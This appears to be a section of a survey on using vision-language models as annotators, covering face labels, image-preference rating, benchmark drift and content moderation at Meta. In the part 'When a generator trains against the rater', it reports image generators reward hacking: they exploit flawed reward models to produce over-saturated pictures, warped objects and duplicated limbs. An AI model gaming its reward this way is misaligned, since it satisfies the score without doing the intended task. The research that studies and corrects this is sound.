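Researchers compared human and machine descriptions of people well before vision-language models became common. In *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) collected tags from six image-tagging programs and from crowd workers in two English-speaking regions, all for the same photographs of people. They treated the two groups of workers as separate taggers, and sorted the tags into types of concept so that others could audit the programs for social bias. With two human groups, an auditor can see whether a program differs from people in general or only from people in one place.

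*Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024) tested the open model LLaVA-NeXT with 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 faces from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The model's answers matched the original human labels 79.5% of the time. Two reviewers then relabelled the disputed cases, and the model matched the majority of the three labels 89.1% of the time.

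The second figure needs care because the reviewers looked only at cases where the model and the original human labels disagreed. They missed any mistakes the two shared, and relabelling could only raise the model's score. The original labels benefit in the same way. Lu and Zhong's counts imply that these labels matched the majority 90.4% of the time, so the model did almost as well.

After relabelling, the model matched the majority on 96% of labels that Lu and Zhong classed as objective, such as eyeglasses and hats, but only 81% of those they classed as subjective, such as "big nose" and "attractive". Before relabelling, the model and the original annotators had agreed on "attractive" for 59% of faces, and on "pale skin" for 23%. Agreement as low as 23% suggests that the model and the annotators applied "pale skin" differently, so a definition with example pictures might help more than a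 better model.

#### When people are wrong too

Matching people's judgements is a poor goal if those judgements have no basis. People readily decide from a face whether someone is trustworthy or competent, although research has found little or no truth in these impressions. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in features known to affect such impressions. GPT-4o reliably chose the face that people would choose, even with pictures of monkeys. It also chose between faces when asked who was more likely to be a human trafficker and whom to hire as a university president. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually showed an even stronger bias on the questions they were given.

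A model like this could pass the alternative annotator test on "trustworthy", because the test only measures agreement with people. Its labels might be useful in a study of first impressions, but they would be worthless as information about the people in the photographs, as would the human labels.

#### Labels with no answer in the pixels

A camera records someone's clothes, hair, skin and expression at one moment, but not their gender identity, ethnicity or feelings. If a man and a woman look the same in their photographs, an annotator who has only the photographs must give both the same label, so one label will be wrong. A more skilled annotator, a sharper photograph or a larger model would not prevent this error.

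LLaVA-NeXT and CelebA's annotators agreed on whether to label a face "male" in 98.6% of cases, more often than for any other attribute. This shows that they interpreted the same visual cues in the same way, but not that the labels are correct. Public information may confirm a celebrity's label, but usually only a stranger in a street scene can confirm theirs.

Ethnicity is also hard to label because countries use different categories, so the same person may belong to different groups under two schemes. Emotion is hard to label because the same smile can express joy, embarrassment or politeness. A dataset's "correct" emotion may differ from what the person felt. Hallmen and colleagues, for example, used photographs of people who had been asked to show a particular expression, so the reference labels record the pose.

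Before choosing an annotator, a project should therefore decide what the label is supposed to record.

| What the project wants to know | Example of a label | Where the reference label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible | "Smiling" | Careful annotators with a clear definition |
| How viewers see the person | "Seen as happy by 7 of 10 viewers" | A sample of the relevant viewers |
| What is true of the person | "Felt happy" | The person in the photograph |

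In the Montreal study, Mushkani avoided guesses about identity by having annotators record visible details, such as mobility aids, and leave out gender and ethnicity. A model can often label such visible details. It may also be able to estimate how particular viewers see someone, if the project has tested it against those viewers. But to learn how the people shown felt or how they identify, the project has to ask them. If it can't, it should name the label "perceived gender" or "perceived emotion", so that later users don't mistake an impression for a fact about the person.

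## Rating the quality and appeal of images

How much people like a picture is a fact about the viewers. Companies that make image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, collect millions of viewers' judgements to rank generators and train reward models. A reward model predicts how much people would like a new picture, so it can score a generator's output during training, when there are too many pictures for people to rate by hand. Many developers now also use a general vision-language model to do the ranking.

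### From choices to scores

Most projects show people two pictures made from the same prompt and ask which is better, since one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. If pictures A and B have scores s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>, the model assumes that A beats B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Leaderboards often convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

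A reward model uses the same formula, but a neural network calculates the score from the picture and its prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare two pictures without knowing which generator made each. For each vote, training raised the chosen picture's score relative to the other's. The open generator FLUX.2-dev then made 24 pictures per prompt, and further training made it more likely to produce pictures like those that scored well.

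With some additions to the reward, this raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 Elo points in live voting on Arena, which means the new version should beat the old one about 60% of the time. The training votes came from the same site, so the gain might be smaller with another audience.

### What overall agreement hides

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) examined whether models judge pictures for the same reasons as people. More than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of generated pictures. They recorded which picture was better overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, style, visual glitches, anatomy, composition, and whether the requested objects were present. Five vision-language models answered the same questions, and four specialised scoring models gave only overall scores.

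The study concludes that the best models align well with people overall, but its figures show only moderate agreement. GPT-4o's overall choices had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ones and a kappa of 0.18. PickScore, a small model trained on human choices, had 0.50 and 0.16. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts "slightly better" versus "much better" as a full disagreement. Even so, college students who rated some of the material had a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70 with the researchers, depending on the attribute.

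The models also weighted the attributes differently from people. People's overall choices were strongly related to every attribute except whether the requested objects were present, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were closely related to that attribute. People who preferred a picture's composition usually also thought it did better at including the requested objects, whereas GPT-4o's answers on the separate attributes were barely related to one another.

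Two raters can agree on most pairs of pictures for different reasons, because good qualities tend to occur together. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs, the more colourful picture also has the better-drawn hands. A rater who looks only at colour and another who looks only at hands will agree on those 80 pairs and disagree only on the other 20.

Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore built simpler tests that each isolated one attribute. The table shows accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

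| Question | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body pose possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Is the object on the stated side? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Is this the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

The body poses came from a 3D model of a person, with the joints bent beyond the human range in half of the pictures. The vision-language models often judged energetic but normal poses, such as kicking a football, to be impossible. When the researchers asked for the joint angles first, the models gave reasonable angles but judged the poses no more accurately.

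A fourth test, of aesthetics, used reference scores from another model, AesExpert. The human evaluator's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with those scores, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Claude and 0.85 for the best trained model. The trained model had therefore learned to match AesExpert's scores, which is different from learning what people find beautiful.

These were models from 2024, and newer ones predict overall preferences better. *MJ1* (2026) reports average scores of 63.5% for GPT-4.1 and 72.2% for GPT-5 across four kinds of task in MMRB2, a benchmark for models that judge pictures and text. For *PixelBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored pixel art by twelve entrants per task. Its ranking matched the human ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.53, which means the model and the people put roughly three pairs in four in the same order. Showing the model a reference picture raised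 tau only to 0.56. These are overall results, so the newer models may still weigh the attributes differently from people.

### When a generator trains against the rater

A rater that ignores hands can still rank finished pictures fairly well, as long as the colourful ones usually have good hands. Training a generator to score highly with that rater breaks this correlation through what researchers call reward hacking. Adding colour raises the score and worse hands don't lower it, so awkward pairs like the 20 in the example become more common.

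When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on predicted preference alone, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. Even the best version from that run beat the original only 50.7% of the time when Gemini 3.5 Flash compared them, and 41.7% when GPT-5.4 did. The researchers got better results by adding checklists, which a model used to check that each picture contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing extra. The generator was still rewarded for some faults, such as putting garbled lettering on a napkin and making something like a photograph when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. The researchers then wrote a detector for each of these faults and cancelled the reward for pictures that had them.

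In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in turn. HPS, a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences, led to vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. A reward based on an object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward led to faults such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, and combining two rewards helped only partly.

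To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one visibly faulty one. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, and a widely used aesthetics scorer did so in 42%. The best existing reward model reached 68%, with ties counted as half. A vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 labelled pictures reached 80%, and adding it to the training made the generator's pictures more realistic. A small set of human labels on the right attribute can therefore fix a fault that remains after training on a large set of overall preferences.

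Reward models can also learn preferences that have nothing to do with the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven scoring models on 16,000 edited pictures of faces and found a bias towards attractive ones, whatever the caption, though differences in the quality of the edits may have affected the scores. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to human raters put the least weight on personal taste. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, and that optimising pictures for these scores turned varied subjects into White ones. If the bias came from the raters, a model that copied their choices more accurately would be more biased.

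### Scores that drift as generators improve

An automatic score should be more reliable for judging whether a picture matches its prompt than whether people like it, because the match is more a matter of fact. GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts, such as a suitcase under a table. A detector trained on COCO finds the objects, CLIP checks their colours, and a formula compares the positions of their bounding boxes. When GenEval came out, its results matched people's judgements on 83% of pictures.

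In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was still true. Three people judged each picture from eight generators, giving 23,226 judgements in all. The table shows the share of pictures that matched the prompt for six of the generators, with the newer ones towards the bottom.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
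| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap between GenEval's scores and people's judgments grew from about 2 points to 17.7, although papers often claim progress based on a gain of 2 or 3. The rankings also differed, with GenEval placing Gemini's generator below Bagel while people placed it first. The scoring software had stayed the same, but the pictures had changed in ways it could not judge well. For example, its position formula tends to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much.

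*EPIC* (2026) found more evidence of this. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. The check covered only these rejected pictures, so it would have missed any incorrect pictures that GenEval had passed.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen models, asking each whether a picture showed what the prompt described. Each model agreed well with people about images from generators released before it, but less well about images from later ones. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation reduced the decline, although the researchers warn that this method may drift too.

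### Favouring machine-made pictures

GenEval scored new generated pictures too low, but other scorers seem to score them too high. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) mixed real and generated pictures in a test of image search. The search models tended to rank the generated ones higher, although they were no more relevant to the query. Adding generated pictures to the training data made the bias stronger, so it could reinforce itself as more of them appear online.

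*Position* (2025), a paper on artistic expression, tested the reward model HPSv3 on 2,928 images from photography sites, all of which deliberately broke the usual rules of beauty. It paired each photograph with a clean generated picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored the generated picture higher even when the prompt asked for the unpolished look. The generated pictures were also more polished, so the scores may reflect polish rather than origin. Because generated pictures are usually polished, photographers whose work competes with them would be at a disadvantage either way.

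A rater can also favour systems that resemble it. In *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin (2024) had GPT-4V rate how well pictures illustrated sections of Wikipedia, then used the ratings to rank 16 image-search systems. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.4 on one measure of search quality and 0.5 on another, whereas earlier research had found 0.9 between two sets of human judgements. On the first measure, systems built on CLIP scored about 11% lower than the others under human judgements, but nearly twice as high as the others under GPT-4V's. Yang and Lin suggest that GPT-4V may itself have used CLIP to represent images.

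GPT-4V is long out of date, and none of these three studies covers current vision-language models. A fair test would use pairs of real and generated pictures that people like equally, and count how often the model rates the generated one higher.

### What model raters can do

The case for model raters is strongest for ranking generators by their average performance. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), which tests how well pictures follow their prompts, GPT-5.6 agreed with the human consensus on only 87% of individual judgements, but its ranking of the generators correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking. Averaging over many pictures cancels mistakes that affect all generators equally, but not mistakes that depend on the generator, such as GenEval's strictness with newer ones or GPT-4V's preference for CLIP.

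A model can also rate millions of pictures without fatigue, though its answers may be less consistent than they seem. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of eight pictures. Shuffling the pictures changed its choice in 62.5% of groups. With all five open models tested, adding a picture that the model itself judged worse could switch its choice between two better ones.

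The researchers largely fixed both problems by showing the model two pictures at a time, in both orders, and combining the answers. For eight pictures, this takes 56 requests instead of one. They then scored the model's choices on a scale where picking at random gets 0% and always picking the picture that people rated highest gets 100%. The new method scored 38%, compared with 28% when they showed the model all the pictures at once. The model was much more consistent with the new method, but it still often missed the picture people liked most.

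Better vision can't fully close this gap, because people with equally good eyesight like different things. In Omar and colleagues' data, people choosing among generated images hardly agreed. In *Jury Duty* (2026), groups of raters from different cultures agreed on what pictures showed, but their evaluations had a correlation of −0.12. A single score can't represent both groups, and a model trained on one group's votes can't detect when tastes or the audience change.

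Developers therefore still need fresh human ratings, from the people the pictures are meant for and on pictures from the newest generators. Ban and colleagues found that model raters can disagree badly. One trained version of the generator Ideogram 4 beat the original 40% of the time according to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 58% of the time according to GPT-5.4. About 400 independent human votes, with a margin of error of five percentage points, would be enough to show whether people preferred the trained version.

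## Moderating harmful images and video

The label "harmful" can record either that an image upsets or hurts people (a response label) or that it breaks a platform's rule (a policy label). *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a picture that an image generator made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". The man looks covered in blood, and 28 people marked the picture as violent, while four marked it as not harmful. Their answers are good evidence of how viewers react, but they don't show whether the picture breaks a ban on gore, because that depends on whether the ban covers paint that looks like blood.

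Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, use the terms "crowd raters" and "trained raters" for the people who give these two kinds of label. A model that replaces crowd raters has to predict how a population will react, while one that replaces trained raters has to apply a written rule to a picture. A model could be good at one job and poor at the other, so each job needs its own test.

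### What people find harmful

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected response labels from a deliberately varied crowd for *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 637 people's ratings of 1,000 generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. The pictures came from a public challenge to use innocent-looking prompts to make image generators produce harmful pictures. In DIVE, 450 pictures concern bias, such as stereotypes about a nationality, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

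The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pictures from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.24, barely above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for testing whether a model can replace people.

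The low figure is partly due to how Rastogi and colleagues chose the pictures. Five trained raters had already labelled each one, and the researchers favoured pictures the raters had disagreed about. Pictures that nearly everyone had called unsafe made up about half of the original collection but only 11% of DIVE. People would probably agree more about a random sample of generated pictures.

#### Differences between groups

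When judging harm to themselves, women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. These gaps are small compared with the variation between individuals. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, and the equivalent probability for a Black rater and a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Age made almost no difference, and the gaps between genders and ethnic groups narrowed when people judged harm to others.

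A rater's demographic group only weakly predicts their answer. Of all the combinations of age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another most, but their agreement was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. One rater from each group therefore can't represent that group's view.

Small differences can still change decisions when a panel votes. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and looked for pictures that a panel from one group would usually call unsafe but a panel of everyone else would usually call safe. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, there were 24 to 28 such pictures in the bias category, or 5% to 6% of it. White panels would have missed 17 pictures in that category that other panels flagged. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so these groups can't represent people elsewhere. The "East Asian" group also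 included people who identified as Middle Eastern.

#### The reasons people gave

Raters could also explain their answers, and Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments they left. A third of the raters wrote nothing and 14% wrote more than 20 comments each, so the comments over-represent a minority who commented often.

Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion (233 times), sometimes about pictures they had not marked as harmful. They also reacted to bad drawing. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another noticed a distorted face and called the picture harmless. Although the instructions told raters to focus on the picture, they judged the prompt as well, and one said the prompt for a harmless picture was clearly harmful. A caption on a platform could affect people's judgements in the same way.

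A single harm score mixes these reactions, so a model trained on such scores might learn to treat a badly drawn face as dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest asking raters for a primary and a secondary concern, since nudity seemed to distract them from other problems, such as stereotypes. Women's answers differed from men's, and the researchers checked whether this was because so many of the pictures showed women. Leaving out the 350 sexual or gender-related pictures barely changed the difference, so it probably has another cause.

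#### A model as the judge

Rastogi and colleagues asked a small open model, a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters, to rate the pictures on the same scale. Kendall's tau between its scores and people's was 0.02, which means practically no relationship. When they prompted the model to take the viewpoint of a particular group, tau rose to 0.23. Adding examples of ratings made no further difference.

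The improvement may have come only from explaining the scale, not from adding a group's viewpoint. The first prompt did not specify which end of the 0-to-4 scale meant harmful, whereas the prompt with a viewpoint explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. A fair comparison would include this explanation in both prompts. It would also check whether asking the model to imitate young Black women brings its ratings closer to theirs than asking it to imitate older White men does.

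Even an excellent model would have scored well below 1, because the human reference for each group was usually one person's rating. Current models are much larger and would probably do better. But size alone may not be enough, since the larger models that Zhao and colleagues tested on street scenes rarely reproduced the differences between groups of people.

### When reactions and rules disagree

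DIVE's pictures also have policy labels from the trained raters and verdicts from two models built to detect unsafe images, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. By majority vote, the trained raters called 24% of the pictures unsafe, while ShieldGemma called 25% unsafe and LlavaGuard 34%. But all three agreed on only 60% of the pictures, with 9% judged unsafe and 51% safe, and disagreed on the other 40%.

All three passed many of the pictures that the crowd judged harmful for showing bias. Rastogi and colleagues count these as false negatives, or missed cases. That is correct if the label should record people's reactions, but a picture can offend people without breaking a rule. One picture in DIVE shows a secretary sitting on a table, and people called it sexual about as often as they called it stereotyped. A platform might choose to allow it. If the platform wants such pictures removed, it should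 first change the rule, because a model that applies the old rule correctly will keep passing them.

The choice between the two standards also affects which annotators look unreliable. Using the same data, Mishra and colleagues measured whether each group gave higher scores to more serious violations. The Latinx and East Asian groups did worst when the trained raters' labels defined what was serious, and the Black groups did worst when the rest of the crowd's labels did. A project that dropped annotators for disagreeing with the crowd could therefore lose many of its Black raters, although they didn't stand out when compared with the trained raters. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude groups.

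Policy labels can shift too, even when the rule stays the same, because they depend on how reviewers learned it. Meta, which owns Instagram, has people label samples of content to estimate how common violations are. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows. The same model could score quite differently against labels from before and after those changes.

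### Testing models on written rules

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional reviewers on brand safety, which means keeping adverts away from videos the advertiser wants to avoid. The comparison used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. A third were candidates for the drugs, alcohol and tobacco category, a third for death, injury and military conflict, and a third for children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. The reviewers judged at most the first minute of each video and labelled 823 videos as risky and 677 as safe.

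The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category. The table gives average scores over the three categories, and the cost of labelling all 1,500 videos.

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
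| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

The reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms than Gemini but missed 36% of the videos showing death, injury or conflict.

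Much of the evidence was in the text that came with the videos. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.87 with or without images, although the images accounted for $381 of the $419 cost of running it with both. Images helped Gemini 2.0 Flash more, raising its F1 on death, injury and conflict from 0.79 to 0.91. In 89% of the risky videos, reviewers found signs of the risk in at least two of three sources: text, pictures and sound. High scores on these videos are therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge a photograph posted without a caption.

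#### The models' mistakes

Several mistakes came from reading words without their context. All six models that Levi and colleagues tested put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two did the same with a video about a lawn-care company titled "grass dealer". The Gemini models classed adult content about "sex toys" as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". Every model also failed to recognise a children's story told by someone in a furry costume.

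The models generally did worse on videos in languages other than English, which made up about two thirds of the set. Levi and colleagues don't give scores for each language, so a platform can't tell from the average whether a model would be acceptable in Arabic or Japanese.

People also made mistakes that the models avoided. One reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, and a senior colleague then corrected the reviewer. All six models correctly put the video in the category of death, injury and conflict.

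#### How fair the comparison is

That correction also shows how the study scored the reviewers. A senior team member checked a sample of their labels, and their score depends on how many that person overturned. The models' scores depend on whether they matched the finished labels. If the senior team member missed a reviewer's mistake, it counted as a success for the reviewer and an error for any model that got the video right.

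Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But the rules in this test are simpler than many moderation rules. An advertiser may want to avoid every video that features alcohol, whatever its purpose, and a model can apply that rule by spotting a bottle. Platforms often allow a picture of a dead body in a news report but ban it in a post that celebrates the killing, so a model has to judge the purpose of the post as well as recognise the body.

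### False alarms when violations are rare

More than half of the videos in the test were risky, whereas most posts on a real platform are harmless. The test scores can be converted to a more realistic mix. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 0.98, so it found about 807 of the 823 risky videos. Its precision was 0.84, so it must have flagged about 960 videos in total. About 154 of the 677 safe videos were therefore false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 23%.

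If 100 of every 10,000 videos were risky, the model would, at the same rates, find 98 of them and wrongly flag about 2,250 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be right. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-4o and the reviewers. It also includes a prevalence of 0.15%, the lower end of Meta's estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook, which Meta bases on views rather than posts.

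| Annotator | False alarms on safe videos | Flags right in the test | Flags right at 1% prevalence | Flags right at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 84% | 4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 94% | 12% | 2% |
| Professional reviewers | 2% | 98% | 29% | 6% |

At these false-alarm rates, the reviewers' flags would also be mostly wrong, which suggests that the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary uploads. The safe videos in the test were drawn from candidates for each risky category, so many of them, like the "grass dealer" video, probably resembled risky ones. Most uploads, such as a clip of someone icing a cake, are much easier to distinguish from videos of drugs or warfare.

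When 1% of videos are risky, a model that finds 98% of them can wrongly flag only about 1% of safe videos if at least half of its flags are to be right. When 0.15% are risky, that limit falls to about 0.15%. The test can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would meet either limit, because that requires a random sample of real uploads.

Figures from live platforms can mislead in the opposite direction. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure is also a share of all content rather than of removals. If a platform removes 0.2% of posts and half of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed only 0.1% of posts. To judge how accurate the removals are, an outsider would need to know the total number of removals.

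### Meta's move to automated review

Meta has used AI for years to find spam and abuse, but until recently it relied on people for many of the harder decisions. WYSU (2025) quotes a report in which Meta described language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta had also begun using them to clear posts it was highly confident were harmless, so that reviewers could focus on others.

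In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would extend more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its current methods. It would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture as one of these companies. People would still have a role in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

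According to the announcement, the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation in early tests as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had found. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the same report put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its reason for automating was quality rather than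 cost.

#### The claim of fewer mistakes

Meta told the *Financial Times* in June that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. It repeated these figures in November, so they aren't evidence of progress since June. Meta has given them as averages, without the number of posts in the test, the underlying error rates or the results for each language.

The average is much less impressive than the March results for sexual solicitation. Unless those results were unusual or have since worsened, the models must have improved much less on some other kinds of content. They may be worse than people at a few kinds, and the average doesn't help users whose posts are of those kinds.

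A model can have a lower error rate than human reviewers and still make more errors in total if it removes more posts. Suppose human reviewers remove 10,000 posts and 100 of those removals are mistakes. A model with 13% fewer mistakes per removal would make 87 mistakes if it removed the same number of posts, but about 104 if it removed 12,000.

#### What employees report

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which some employees gave *The Guardian* a very different account in November. They described "skeleton teams" trying to moderate huge platforms, and said some teams they needed to contact no longer existed. In their view, the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. Users then find it harder than before to reach someone who can correct the mistake.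 Meta denied that its moderation was failing and pointed to its test results and users' right to appeal.

Outside counts show more complaints but not what caused the increase. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a news report on the same interviews, includes figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about six times the 2025 total. Some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown, and the counts don't show whether a model or a person made each decision.

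The employees and Meta could both be right. Staff who handle complaints see the cases that went wrong, often in politics or in less common languages, while Meta's tests average results across all kinds of posts. The employees may also fear for their jobs, and Meta has a financial reason to favour automation. Independent testers could settle much of the disagreement if Meta gave them a random sample of decisions in each language.

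Missed violations are harder to count, because nobody appeals against a post that stays up. Harrison Dupré reports in *Futurism* that the outlet found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta had failed to remove even after users reported them. These examples don't show how common missed violations are. The usual way to estimate that is to have people label a sample of what remains on the platform, but Meta says it has begun using AI for this too. If similar models remove posts and then label the sample, they may miss the same violations both times, and the estimate will be too low.

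### Wrongful restrictions and appeals

Mistaken restrictions can disrupt political activity, as two disputes in October 2026 show. Wallace reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. The organisers couldn't get back into the account for several hours. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of limiting its reach during the election, and a court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side.

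Neither case is good evidence about a model's ability to judge pictures. Meta first attributed the No Kings suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day to a tool that was reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. One of the complaints in Brazil was that automatic translation had turned "future prisoner" into "future president". But misjudging a photograph could lead to the same kind of restriction, and both restrictions came when even a short delay mattered. Meta told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a promise ordinary users do not have.

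European Union law requires human involvement when users challenge a moderation decision. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act makes all but the smallest platforms offer a free complaints system, which also covers decisions to leave reported content up. Platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the outcomes. A model can still make the first decision. The wording is also unclear about how closely a person must look at the picture before confirming the model's decision.

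Appeals can correct only the mistakes that people challenge. Suppose a model removes 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them wrongly, and users appeal one in ten of the wrongful removals. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 900 of the wrongly removed pictures stay down. The rate of successful appeals is also a poor measure of a model's accuracy, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who lost a business account has more reason to appeal than someone who lost a holiday photograph, and many people may not know they can appeal.

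### The people who watch

One reason to automate moderation is to spare people the psychological harm of viewing disturbing material. Even DIVE's raters, who typically spent 37 minutes on about 50 pictures, commented that some images frightened them or gave them chills. They had signed up for studies with harmful content, and each picture stayed hidden until they chose to see it. Professional moderators see far more such material, often for low pay. Harrison Dupré writes that critics have called Sama, which long moderated content for Meta in Africa, a "sweatshop".

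Meta's March plan lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work that suits machines better. Whether this helps the remaining moderators depends on how much each has to watch. If a company halves the graphic material that needs human review and also halves the number of moderators, each person sees as much as before. The work could even become harder, because models tend to handle the obvious cases and leave the ambiguous ones, which moderators have to look at for longer. Even so, fewer people would be exposed to the material, which is a benefit.

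If a model only flags videos for people to check, reviewers still have to watch every risky video it finds. At the 4% precision calculated for Gemini 2.0 Flash, they would also watch about 23 harmless videos for every risky one. Better precision would save a great deal of time by filtering out most of the harmless videos. But to reduce reviewers' exposure to the risky ones, the platform has to let the model remove some videos without anyone watching them, and accept its mistakes.

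That choice is hardest for images of child abuse, because viewing them can do severe harm, and so can a false report, which could put an innocent person under investigation. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent more than 2 million reports of such photographs and videos to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Checking every image by hand would expose people to an enormous amount of this material.

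## Dividing the work between models and people

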